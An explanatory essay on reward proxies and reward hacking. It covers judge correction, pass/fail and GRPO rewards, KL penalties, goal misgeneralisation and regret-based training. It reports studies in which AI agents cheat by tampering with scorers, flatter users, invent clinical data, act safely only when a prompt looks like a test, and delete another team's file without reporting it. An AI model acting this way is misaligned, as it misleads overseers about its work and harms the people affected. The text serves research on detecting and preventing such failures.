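A proxy's average error is a poor guide to how much harm it can do, because optimisation favours answers that the proxy overrates. One simple way to optimise a proxy is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) notes that, judged by the proxy, the chosen answer beats an ordinary one n times out of n + 1. Going from 4 answers to 100 therefore raises the apparent win rate from 80 to 99 per cent. But the regret can grow roughly in proportion to the proxy's error times √n, so the same change can increase it fivefold.

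Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a developer who trains a language model on the scores of a cheap automatic judge. The developer can first correct the judge with a small number of expert labels. They model training as multiplying the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and then rescaling, where β is the strength of optimisation. The regret is then at most

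β/2 × coverage × error.

The error is the variance of the difference between the judge's scores and the true reward, over the kinds of answers the experts label. The coverage factor is large if training could make some answer much more common than it is among the labelled answers.

Suppose 99 per cent of a model's answers are good, and both the judge and the experts score them 0. The other 1 per cent are bad, with a true reward of −1, but the judge scores them 1. The judge's average squared error is only 0.04, so it looks accurate. But with β = 5, training multiplies the weight of the bad answers by about 148, and they become 60 per cent of the model's answers. If the experts label answers from the original model, the coverage factor is 60, so the bound is 2.5 × 60 × 0.04, or about 6. The actual regret, which includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, is about 1. The bound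 is loose, but its high value is a correct warning that the judge isn't safe to optimise.

Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore recommend labelling answers that training could make common, even if they are rare now. Their method for choosing these answers assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the judge's scores, and developers usually can't verify this assumption.

They tested this on a small model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. Another model used eight labelled notes to rewrite the judge's instructions. When the eight were ordinary notes, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose during training from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent, and average quality fell from 0.651 to 0.563. When the eight came from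 the recommended sample, the share fell to 1.0 per cent and average quality was 0.658. A stronger language model provided the labels and the quality scores, so the experiment doesn't show that doctors would agree with either.

In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was originally wrong 3.1 per cent of the time, and optimising for the uncorrected judge raised this to 37.7 per cent. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on ordinary answers still left the error rate above 33 per cent, because nearly all the labels went to correct answers. With the same number of labels on the recommended sample, the error rate was 2.1 per cent. The researchers could calculate the effect of optimisation exactly because each question had only two possible answers, whereas real training is less predictable.

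A designer can also correct a proxy after seeing the behaviour it produces. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, train a policy on the proxy and ask people to compare its behaviour with a reference policy's. They then adjust the proxy, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and repeat the process. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy, and the repaired proxy is unhackable if only those two policies are considered. The proof assumes, among other things, that the comparisons contain no mistakes.

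They tried this in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato environments, using simulated comparisons that contained some mistakes. The final policies were better than the reference policy in all four. But in the insulin simulation, further training on the repaired proxy eventually made the true return fall again. A guarantee about two policies doesn't rule this out, because longer training can produce a third policy.

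## Pass/fail and capped rewards in training language models

Developers train language models on many tasks that a program can check. The program runs the model's code against tests, or compares its answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and usually gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. According to NIST, the US standards agency, developers of the most advanced models have increasingly used reinforcement learning for complex work such as software development, and have begun to encounter reward hacking there. As with the investor's bonus plan, a pass/fail reward has a floor and a ceiling even though the good or harm that the work can do is unbounded.

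### How a reward changes a model

Most of this training uses *policy gradients*. The model, which is the policy, draws one answer at random from all those it might give to a prompt. Let π(y) be the probability of answer y and R(y) its reward. The gradient ∇log π(y) is the direction in which to move the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make y more likely. The training program moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to R(y), then repeats this with new answers. Since π(y)∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y), the average update is

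sum of π(y) × R(y) × ∇log π(y) = ∇(expected reward),

so training climbs towards a higher expected reward.

If every answer earns the same reward c, then

expected update = c × sum of π(y)∇log π(y) = c × sum of ∇π(y)

= c × ∇(sum of π(y)) = c × ∇1 = 0.

Probabilities sum to 1, so one answer can become more likely only if others become less likely. Suppose a model has a single parameter, the log-odds of giving the right answer, and currently answers correctly 30 per cent of the time. If every answer earns a reward of 1, a right answer raises the parameter by 0.7 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.3 (both multiplied by a small step size). The average change is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. If right answers still earn 1 but wrong answers earn 0, the average change is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, multiplied by the same step size.

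A model can't hack a constant reward, but it also learns nothing from it. Its behavior stays the same apart from some random drift, which occurs because the updates average to zero but individual updates can be nonzero. The same is true of a reward that varies but doesn't depend on the answer, such as the score of some other answer. But if an agent receives a constant reward of 1 for each *step*, its total reward does depend on what it does, because it collects more by taking longer.

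### What a pass/fail reward leaves out

The expected value of a pass/fail reward is the probability of passing, so training maximises that probability, regardless of the size of a success or failure.

Suppose a coding agent has to free some disk space. If it asks each file's owner before deleting anything, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time and otherwise runs out of time, which does no harm. If it deletes the largest files without asking, it succeeds 99 per cent of the time and otherwise destroys a database. A pass/fail reward favours deleting without asking, whatever the database is worth.

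If the reward for destroying a database is −1, deleting still earns more on average (0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98) than asking (0.95). The penalty has to be more than four times the reward for success. If rewards must stay between −1 and 1, the developer can give 0.2 for a success and −1 for a destroyed database, so that asking earns 0.190 and deleting earns 0.188. Much as with the investor's choice of M, the developer needs to know how bad the worst outcome is and has to shrink the ordinary reward to make room for it. The accident also has to happen during training for the penalty to have any effect, and a loss that occurs once in a million runs may never come up.

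### Clipped scores in Atari games

Researchers who trained programs to play Atari games faced an earlier version of this choice. Some games award one point at a time and others award thousands, which makes it hard to use the same training settings for all of them. Researchers commonly *clipped* each change in score to between −1 and 1 (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*).

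A program trained this way counts scoring events instead of points. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 10 points and the fourth ghost in a row is worth 1,600. After clipping, both are worth 1, so the program gains nothing extra by chasing a ghost instead of eating a nearby pellet. Later Atari programs often rescaled instead of clipping. Some divide scores by their typical size in each game. Others compress their estimates of future score with a function close to a square root, which has no ceiling. With an exact square root, an expected 1,600 points counts for about 13 times as much as an expected 10 points, instead of 160 times.

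Kwa and his co-authors suggest that changing a reward's scale can be harmless if the reward only approximates the real goal. Their example of a harmful case is a stock-trading program, which would ignore huge gains and losses if the developer clipped its profits. A strategy that gains 1 per cent on 95 days out of 100 and loses 30 per cent on the other five loses an average of 0.55 per cent a day. If the developer clips daily returns to between −1 and 1 per cent, it appears to gain an average of 0.90 per cent a day.

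### Comparing a model's answers with one another

Training on one answer at a time is noisy, so developers usually sample a group of answers to the same prompt and compare them. In the *leave-one-out* method, the program replaces each answer's reward with

Rᵢ − average reward of the other answers.

The linear bonus plan gave each of k firms the share

1/k + (rᵢ − average result of the other firms) / (2Mk).

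The bonus plan and leave-one-out use the same expression up to constants. The 1/k is a constant payment, which has no effect on the average update, and dividing by 2Mk only shortens the steps, whose length the developer sets anyway. If two answers in a group of eight pass, leave-one-out gives each passing answer 1 − 1/7 = 0.86 and each failing answer 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. For the same results, with M = 1, the bonus plan would give a firm 17.9 per cent of the money for a pass and 10.7 per cent for a fail.

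Comparison with others is also harmless in both settings, for much the same reason. A firm cannot change its rivals' average, and the model draws each answer independently of the rest. In practice, many training programs subtract the average of the whole group, including the answer being scored. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that this multiplies every leave-one-out score by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. In the example, the scores become 0.75 and −0.25.

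However, the answers all come from one policy and adjust the same parameters, so they don't compete and there is no equilibrium to analyze. Scores can also be negative and need not add up to a fixed budget. Lagziel and Lehrer needed the bound M, but leave-one-out works with rewards of any size. Any ceiling on the reward comes from the checker or the developer's choice.

A firm in Lagziel and Lehrer's model also knows the odds before it invests, so it knows what it would lose by not choosing the best asset. The training program has only the answers that the language model gave. If all eight answers fail, every score is zero and the language model learns nothing from that prompt, even if a better answer exists.

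Groups in which every answer gets the same mark are common. If each answer passes with probability p, this happens in a group of G answers with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a problem that the model solves 5 per cent of the time, that is 66 per cent with groups of eight. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 maths problems, using the success rates of a small open model from 2024. They found that 44 per cent of the problems would produce no update with groups of eight, and 17 per cent with groups of 64, partly because the model had solved 11 per cent of the problems either every time or never.

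One remedy is to discard these groups and sample new ones. Another is to stop comparing answers and give each one a fixed score of 1 for a pass or −1 for a fail. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run that compared answers in groups of four. In that run, 69 per cent of the recorded groups produced no update, and training raised accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points. Accuracy was 45.4 points higher with fixed scores. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, with fixed scores reaching 85.8 per cent accuracy and comparison reaching 81.7 per cent.

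The fixed score is twice the pass/fail reward minus a constant, so both methods optimize the probability of passing. With fresh samples and groups of four, their average updates point in the same direction, but the fixed score's average update is 2.7 times as long. The large difference in results presumably comes from the length and noise of the updates.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. If a fraction q of the answers pass, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives the resulting scores of √((1 − q)/q) for a pass and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a fail.

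| Passes in a group of eight | Pass, average subtracted | Fail, average subtracted | Pass, GRPO | Fail, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.13 | −0.88 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

The division therefore matters most when nearly all the answers pass or nearly all fail. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving it out shrinks the scores by nearly a factor of three when one answer in eight passes. When one in 64 passes, the factor is about eight.

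Without the division, training maximises the average of p, the probability of passing. Bay and Yearick explain that with large groups, GRPO instead maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p, and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the same result. The slope of this function is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so a small increase in p has a weight of 2 on a problem the model solves half the time and about 4.6 on one it solves 5 or 95 per cent of the time.

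Both goals are highest when the model solves every problem, so they conflict only when the model must do worse on some problems to do better on others. Suppose a change would raise the success rate on one problem from 5 to 10 per cent and lower it on another from 50 to 44 per cent. The average would fall from 27.5 to 27 per cent, but the arcsine measure would rise by 0.19 on the harder problem and fall by only 0.12 on the easier one, so GRPO favours the change.

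Bay and Yearick estimate that, on the same maths problems, the division raises the share of training spent on problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent from 13.9 to 24.7 per cent. With groups of eight, the share rises only from 14.3 to 17.0 per cent, because so many of these problems then produce no update. In a simulation, GRPO reached a 99 per cent success rate on the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 88 per cent without the division. The simulation gave each of 6,000 problems its own single-parameter policy, so it leaves out how training on one problem affects another.

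The division also caps rewards that had no upper limit. In a group of G answers, no GRPO score can exceed √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight, however large the reward behind it. This can bring back the investor's problem. Suppose the two assets from the earlier example are two methods of solving a task. Method A earns 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, while method B always earns 2. Suppose also that a group contains four answers from each method.

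Subtracting the group's average gives the A answers a mean score of 4 and the B answers −4, so training moves towards A, as it should. But in 66 per cent of such groups none of the A answers pays off, and dividing by the group's standard deviation then turns B's lead of 2 into a lead of two standard deviations. When one A answer pays off, the A answers lead by only 0.7 standard deviations on average. Over all such groups, the A answers have a mean score of −0.52 and the B answers 0.52, so training moves towards B. Groups of 64 would correct this, but the same mistake would return if the gain were rarer and larger.

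*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* points out that if a developer subtracts a penalty from the reward before the division, the division rescales the penalty too. Subtracting the penalty afterwards avoids this.

### What a cap protects against

For tasks whose answers no program can check, developers often train a language model on the scores of a reward model and penalise it for departing from the language model they started with. The penalty is usually proportional to the *KL divergence*, the sum of P log(P/Q) over all answers, where P is the probability of an answer under the new model and Q is its probability under the original. Kwa and colleagues treat each score as the answer's true quality plus an error, and prove that whether the penalty prevents failure depends on how common very large errors are.

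An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. The model can then raise its average score by at least 10 by picking a very high cutoff t and, with probability 10/t, giving an answer that scores above t. The table shows the KL divergence when the original model gives such answers with probability 1/t³ (a heavy tail) and e⁻ᵗ (a light tail).

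| Cutoff t | How often the new model gives such answers | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can gain 10 points with almost no penalty while behaving as before 99.999 per cent of the time. If true quality has a light tail, the model's answers are then hardly better on average than the original model's. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues think the model would more likely move far from the original, in which case quality might improve.

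If quality and error both have light tails and are independent, and quality has no upper limit, quality rises without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty. Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example in which it fails. Quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only about ordinary answers, those with a quality between −1 and 1. These errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 2. An answer with a very high score is then nearly always an ordinary one with a lucky error. However high a score the developer demands, the average quality settles near 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among ordinary answers the better ones need less luck.)

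Kwa and colleagues also examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. They then searched for text with unusually high scores. If a chat model gave the highest-scoring text from this search in 1 per cent of its answers, its average score would rise by only about 0.02 points, for a KL divergence of 13. The models were small by today's standards, and the search covered a tiny part of all possible text.

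A cap on each answer's score rules out this kind of failure. If scores lie between 0 and 1, an answer that the model gives once in 100,000 times can add at most 0.00001 to the average. A model needs a KL divergence of at least 0.37 to raise its pass rate from 50 to 90 per cent by any means, honest or not. The cap has to apply to each answer because, if only the average is capped, a few enormous scores can still bring it close to the maximum.

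Whether the developer should accept a cap depends on whether extreme scores are usually errors or real outcomes. If a reward model scores one answer a thousand times higher than the rest, that score is probably wrong, and capping it loses little useful information. An extreme loss on a trading account is real, so capping it would understate the damage.

A cap on reward doesn't stop a model from cheating to pass. Suppose the original model cheats 1 per cent of the time and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass half the time. With a KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so cheats remain about 2 per cent of passes. If the task is so hard that only one honest attempt in a thousand passes, cheats are 91 per cent of passes before training, and training makes both cheats and honest passes more common.

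### How often current models cheat

On 1 December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on current models. The tracker covers 20 models and measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

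| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

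The differences at the top of the table are less certain than they look. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's rate. An average of 4 per cent could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario or always in one of the 25. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge how closely the scenarios resemble ordinary work. The company says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

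These rates can't show whether pass/fail rewards cause more cheating than other rewards. The models also differ in size, training data and safety training, and Google's models alone range from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent. To isolate the effect of the reward, someone would have to train copies of the same model with different rewards and change nothing else.

Cheating is difficult to measure. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds known loopholes into the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor in its evaluations to read each agent's reasoning and actions. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats the cheating rates it measures as lower bounds.

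The rate of cheating also depends on what an agent has been told and what it has seen. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, although agents of this kind rarely did so when working alone.

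## Experiments with rewards used outside their training environments

A reward function can work well in training and still lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. The designer may have left something out of it, or the agent may have learned to earn it in a way that only works in training. Researchers have tested two remedies in simple maps and games: making the agent more cautious about its reward, and training it in more varied environments. Both helped, but each relied on knowledge that a designer may not have.

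### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She expects it to encounter only grass and dirt paths. In use it also encounters lava, to which her reward function gives an arbitrary value, and a robot that takes this value literally may drive into the lava.

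Their remedy is for the robot to treat the reward function as evidence about what Alice wanted in the environment she had in mind. *Inverse reward design* assumes that she is more likely to write a reward function if it leads to behaviour she would truly approve of in training:

P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in training).

The number β measures how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

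Suppose each dirt cell costs the robot 1 point. Alice may truly want grass to cost 1 or 5 points, which the robot considers equally likely, and lava to cost 1 or 20, with a 10 per cent chance of 20. On the training map, the robot can reach the target across four cells of dirt or two of grass. Alice writes a cost of 5 for grass and, without thinking about it, leaves lava at 1. A cost of 5 for grass sends the robot along the dirt, while a cost of 1 would have sent it over the grass. With β = 1, the evidence about grass is strong:

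| True cost of grass | True return, dirt route | True return, grass route | Chance that Alice writes 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −2 | 12% |
| 5 | −4 | −10 | 99.8% |

The probability that the true penalty for grass is 5 therefore rises from 50 to 89 per cent, while the probability that the true penalty for lava is 20 stays at 10 per cent. The training map has no lava, so either lava penalty would have led to the same behaviour, and the robot learns nothing about the true penalty from the one the designer wrote.

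On a new map, the robot can either cross two cells of dirt and one of lava or take a detour over six cells of dirt.

| How the robot plans | Value of lava route | Value of detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the written reward | −3 | −6 | lava |
| By the average of the possible rewards | −4.9 | −6 | lava |
| By the worst possible reward | −22 | −6 | detour |

To stay out of the lava, the robot has to know that it is uncertain and also plan for the worst case, as Carroll's principal does when she doesn't know all the agent's actions.

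The robot can't consider every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had it plan for the worst case in a random sample of rewards. If lava is dangerous under 10 per cent of the possible rewards, a sample of ten has a 35 per cent chance of including none of them. The robot behaved more safely when the worst case was taken separately at each step, because then no single sampled reward had to assign a low value to every kind of terrain.

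Planning for the worst case also requires the possible rewards to share a zero point, because adding a constant to one of them can change which reward counts as the worst without changing which behaviour scores highest under it. In the tests, the best zero point was the reward for the robot's average behaviour on the training map. With that choice, a robot that is unsure what Alice wants tries to behave as it did in training.

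### Robots in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. They compared their cautious robot with one that maximised the written reward as given, and counted the runs in which each robot entered lava.

In the simplest of the test's four versions, the robot could recognise lava but the written reward gave lava a random value. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. A reward based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

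In the two harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers. Alice wanted to give a reward of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. She either used 1,000 examples of the three terrains to fit a formula for these rewards, or trained a classifier to recognise the terrains and assigned a reward to each label.

The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. The paper shows the difference in charts but doesn't state the percentages. Both robots did much worse with the classifier, which had to label lava as one of the three terrains it knew and sometimes labeled it as the target.

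The method changes only how cautiously the robot acts on Alice's reward, not the reward itself or her training maps. The robot has to know which environment she had in mind and roughly how good she is at writing rewards. The set of possible rewards also has to include something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this would probably fail if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values and considered only rewards that were weighted sums of them.

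A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) suggests that the robot should ask the designer about unfamiliar things. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and then infers a single true reward from all of them. This would teach the robot about lava only if the designer thought to include lava in one of the environments.

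### Caution in language models

A reward model has a similar weakness, since it gives a score even to answers unlike any in its training data. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose that it should instead give a probability to each possible score. They derive a formula that turns these probabilities into one cautious score:

cautious score = −b × ln(average of e^(−score/b)),

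where a smaller b means more caution. For the lava route, which is worth −3 with 90 per cent probability and −22 otherwise, the formula gives −5.1 if b is 100, −7.5 if b is 10 and −19.7 if b is 1. The detour is worth −6 whatever b is, so the robot switches to it somewhere between b = 100 and b = 10. Averaging the scores of several reward models and taking the lowest score are the two extremes of the formula. A third common rule, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, is an approximation to it.

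*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses the subtraction rule to choose the best of several answers. The method learns from school-level maths problems how to estimate uncertainty, so its estimates may be unreliable on other subjects.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping reasoning models closer to their starting point in an early stage of training led to more reward hacking when they later trained on their own answers. The increase occurred when the models produced answers that were unfamiliar to the reward model. Developers often assume that such conservative early training makes the later stage safer.

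### An agent that ran past the coin

Even a correct reward function can produce an agent with the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right.

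The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that in a new situation the agent remains competent but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was for. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, this one scored badly on the reward function.

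A better reward function would not have helped, because a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end give the same number at every step of every training level, and the training program receives only those numbers. Even a bonus for moving towards the coin would, in training, also be a bonus for moving towards the end. Which goal the agent learns therefore depends on which is easier for its neural network to learn.

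A correct reward during use doesn't help either, because by then the agent is no longer learning from it. Google DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in a certain order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and kept collecting negative rewards, even though it could observe them.

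The CoinRun agent missed the coin far less often when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, and more variation reduced the failures further. The variation doesn't have to cover every position. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins elsewhere. In a maze, though, Langosco and colleagues found that an agent kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear across quite a large region in training.

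This remedy changes the training environments, not the reward. The designer has to know that the coin's position matters, which is obvious only in hindsight. The original 100,000 levels differed in many other ways, but the coin was always at the end. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another agent learned the right goal by continuing to learn on the test levels without reward information, but that requires access to the new situations.

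### What the agent had learned instead

The CoinRun agent had an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that predicted future reward. The critic's prediction was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and about the same whether or not a coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall at the end passable. The critic's prediction was highest just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to move right even though the critic had learned to value the wall, so a designer who checked only the critic's predictions would have been wrong about where the agent was going.

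Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had learned to seek the colour rather than the shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in similar mazes. A designer therefore can't assume that agents will always learn the same feature.

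Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape. Twelve agents had one goal and the rest had two, one after the other. The researchers then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, most of which included an object that had never been its goal. Each agent's choices were surprisingly consistent. The researchers scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and in 90 per cent of the remaining pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

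Agents trained on one goal and then another still valued features of the first. If the goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about what was new in the second goal. Reversing the order of the goals could change the agents' final preferences considerably. Training an agent on a better goal at the end may therefore not remove what it learned earlier.

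### Language models that learn the wrong cue

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reproduces the CoinRun problem with multiple-choice questions. The correct answer was always option A in training, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded choosing A, and the model learned to answer by position. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that learned to behave safely only when a prompt's writing style suggested a test.

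In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a model to fail in this way. They gave a small language model two personas. Alice answers science questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the opposite. The questions are otherwise the same. At first the model used each persona about half the time.

The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A. The model's accuracy on those questions rose from 40 to 63 per cent, and its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40 per cent to zero. The model could still have answered them, but training had taught it to be Alice every time. The same happened with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

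In their simplified mathematical version, training raises a persona's weight at a rate of

current probability × (its average reward − the overall average reward).

If the training questions were evenly divided between the two labels, Alice and Bob would earn the same, so training would favour neither. The model would have to learn a third way of answering that worked for both labels. More varied training therefore helps only if the model can find this third way.

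Barzdukas and colleagues also labelled questions by year. Training on 2025 questions improved the model's answers for 2025 but not for 2026 or 2027, and further training on 2026 questions still didn't help with 2027. A developer who kept updating such a model would always be a year behind. The models are artificial, so the experiments show that this kind of failure is possible but don't measure how common it is.

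*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result about honesty. A model trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of to be honest, even if every verdict in training is correct. The two goals lead to different answers only when the evaluator later makes a mistake.

Cheating learned in training may also transfer only in part. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes training two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks with many exploitable loopholes. Both learned to cheat and also cheated in other settings, including a chess test, but they sometimes ignored shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers.

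### Searching for the revealing mazes

Langosco and colleagues knew which feature to vary, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried to find the important training mazes automatically by minimising worst-case regret. After ordinary training, a mouse may still always run to the corner, because the mazes where this fails are too rare to lower its average return much. An adversary that looks for the highest regret will choose only those mazes, so the mouse has to learn to find the cheese.

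They compared this approach with random sampling in three tasks. The test set was almost entirely revealing mazes, in which the wrong goal usually leads to a worse result. In the first task, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in the second, it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse earned a reward for each chest it opened with a key. Keys were usually scarce, so the mouse could learn to collect them for their own sake.

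One regret-based method stored the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trained on them repeatedly. A second method did the same and also made edited copies of those mazes. The researchers varied the share of revealing mazes in the original supply from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Task | Wrong goal | Share of revealing mazes that random sampling needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
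| Cheese in the corner | reach the corner | about 10% | every version worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the dish | about 1% | worked at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | collect keys | about 10% | depended on how well it estimated regret |

The editing method, when given the exact regret, worked in all three tasks even when only 1 maze in 100,000 was revealing. In the dish task, at the lowest shares of revealing mazes, random sampling achieved less even after 1.5 billion training steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

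### Where regret-based training failed

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in each maze. The researchers could compute this for their small mazes, although for keys and chests they had to check 21,600 collection orders per maze. When they did not use the best possible return, they estimated regret as the highest return the mouse had ever achieved in a maze minus its current average return there.

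This estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the mouse has never opened more than one of the three chests in a revealing maze and now always opens one. Its estimated regret there is 0, although it could open two more. In an ordinary maze where it once opened three chests and now averages two, its estimated regret is 1, so the adversary chooses that maze. In the keys task, the editing method that used estimated regret did worse than random sampling.

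The method also failed when the supply contained no revealing mazes and the edits couldn't create any. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, it worked without revealing mazes in the original supply, but someone still had to decide that those things could change. Some trained mice also failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

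The theoretical guarantee is weaker if the mouse can't see everything it needs. Suppose missing information makes a regret of 0.3 unavoidable in one kind of maze. A policy can then fall 0.3 short of the best return in every other maze and still have the lowest possible worst-case regret.

The mouse learned almost nothing when trained on the mazes with the lowest return. About 80 per cent of the mazes the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent in the ordinary supply. Carroll's principal avoids this problem because she knows at least one profitable action, but the mouse has none in a maze where the cheese can't be reached.

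Regret-based training changes the training environments, not the reward or the agent's caution. The designer doesn't need to know what wrong goal the agent might learn, but she needs to be able to generate environments that would reveal it, estimate regret well, and give the right reward in cases she has never looked at.

### Generated environments for language models

Exact regret is infeasible to compute for most complex tasks. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favours levels with high *learnability*, which the agent solves sometimes but not always. This teaches new skills efficiently, but it could miss wrong goals that regret would expose. For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner never finds cheese placed elsewhere, so mazes with cheese elsewhere would have zero learnability despite their high regret.

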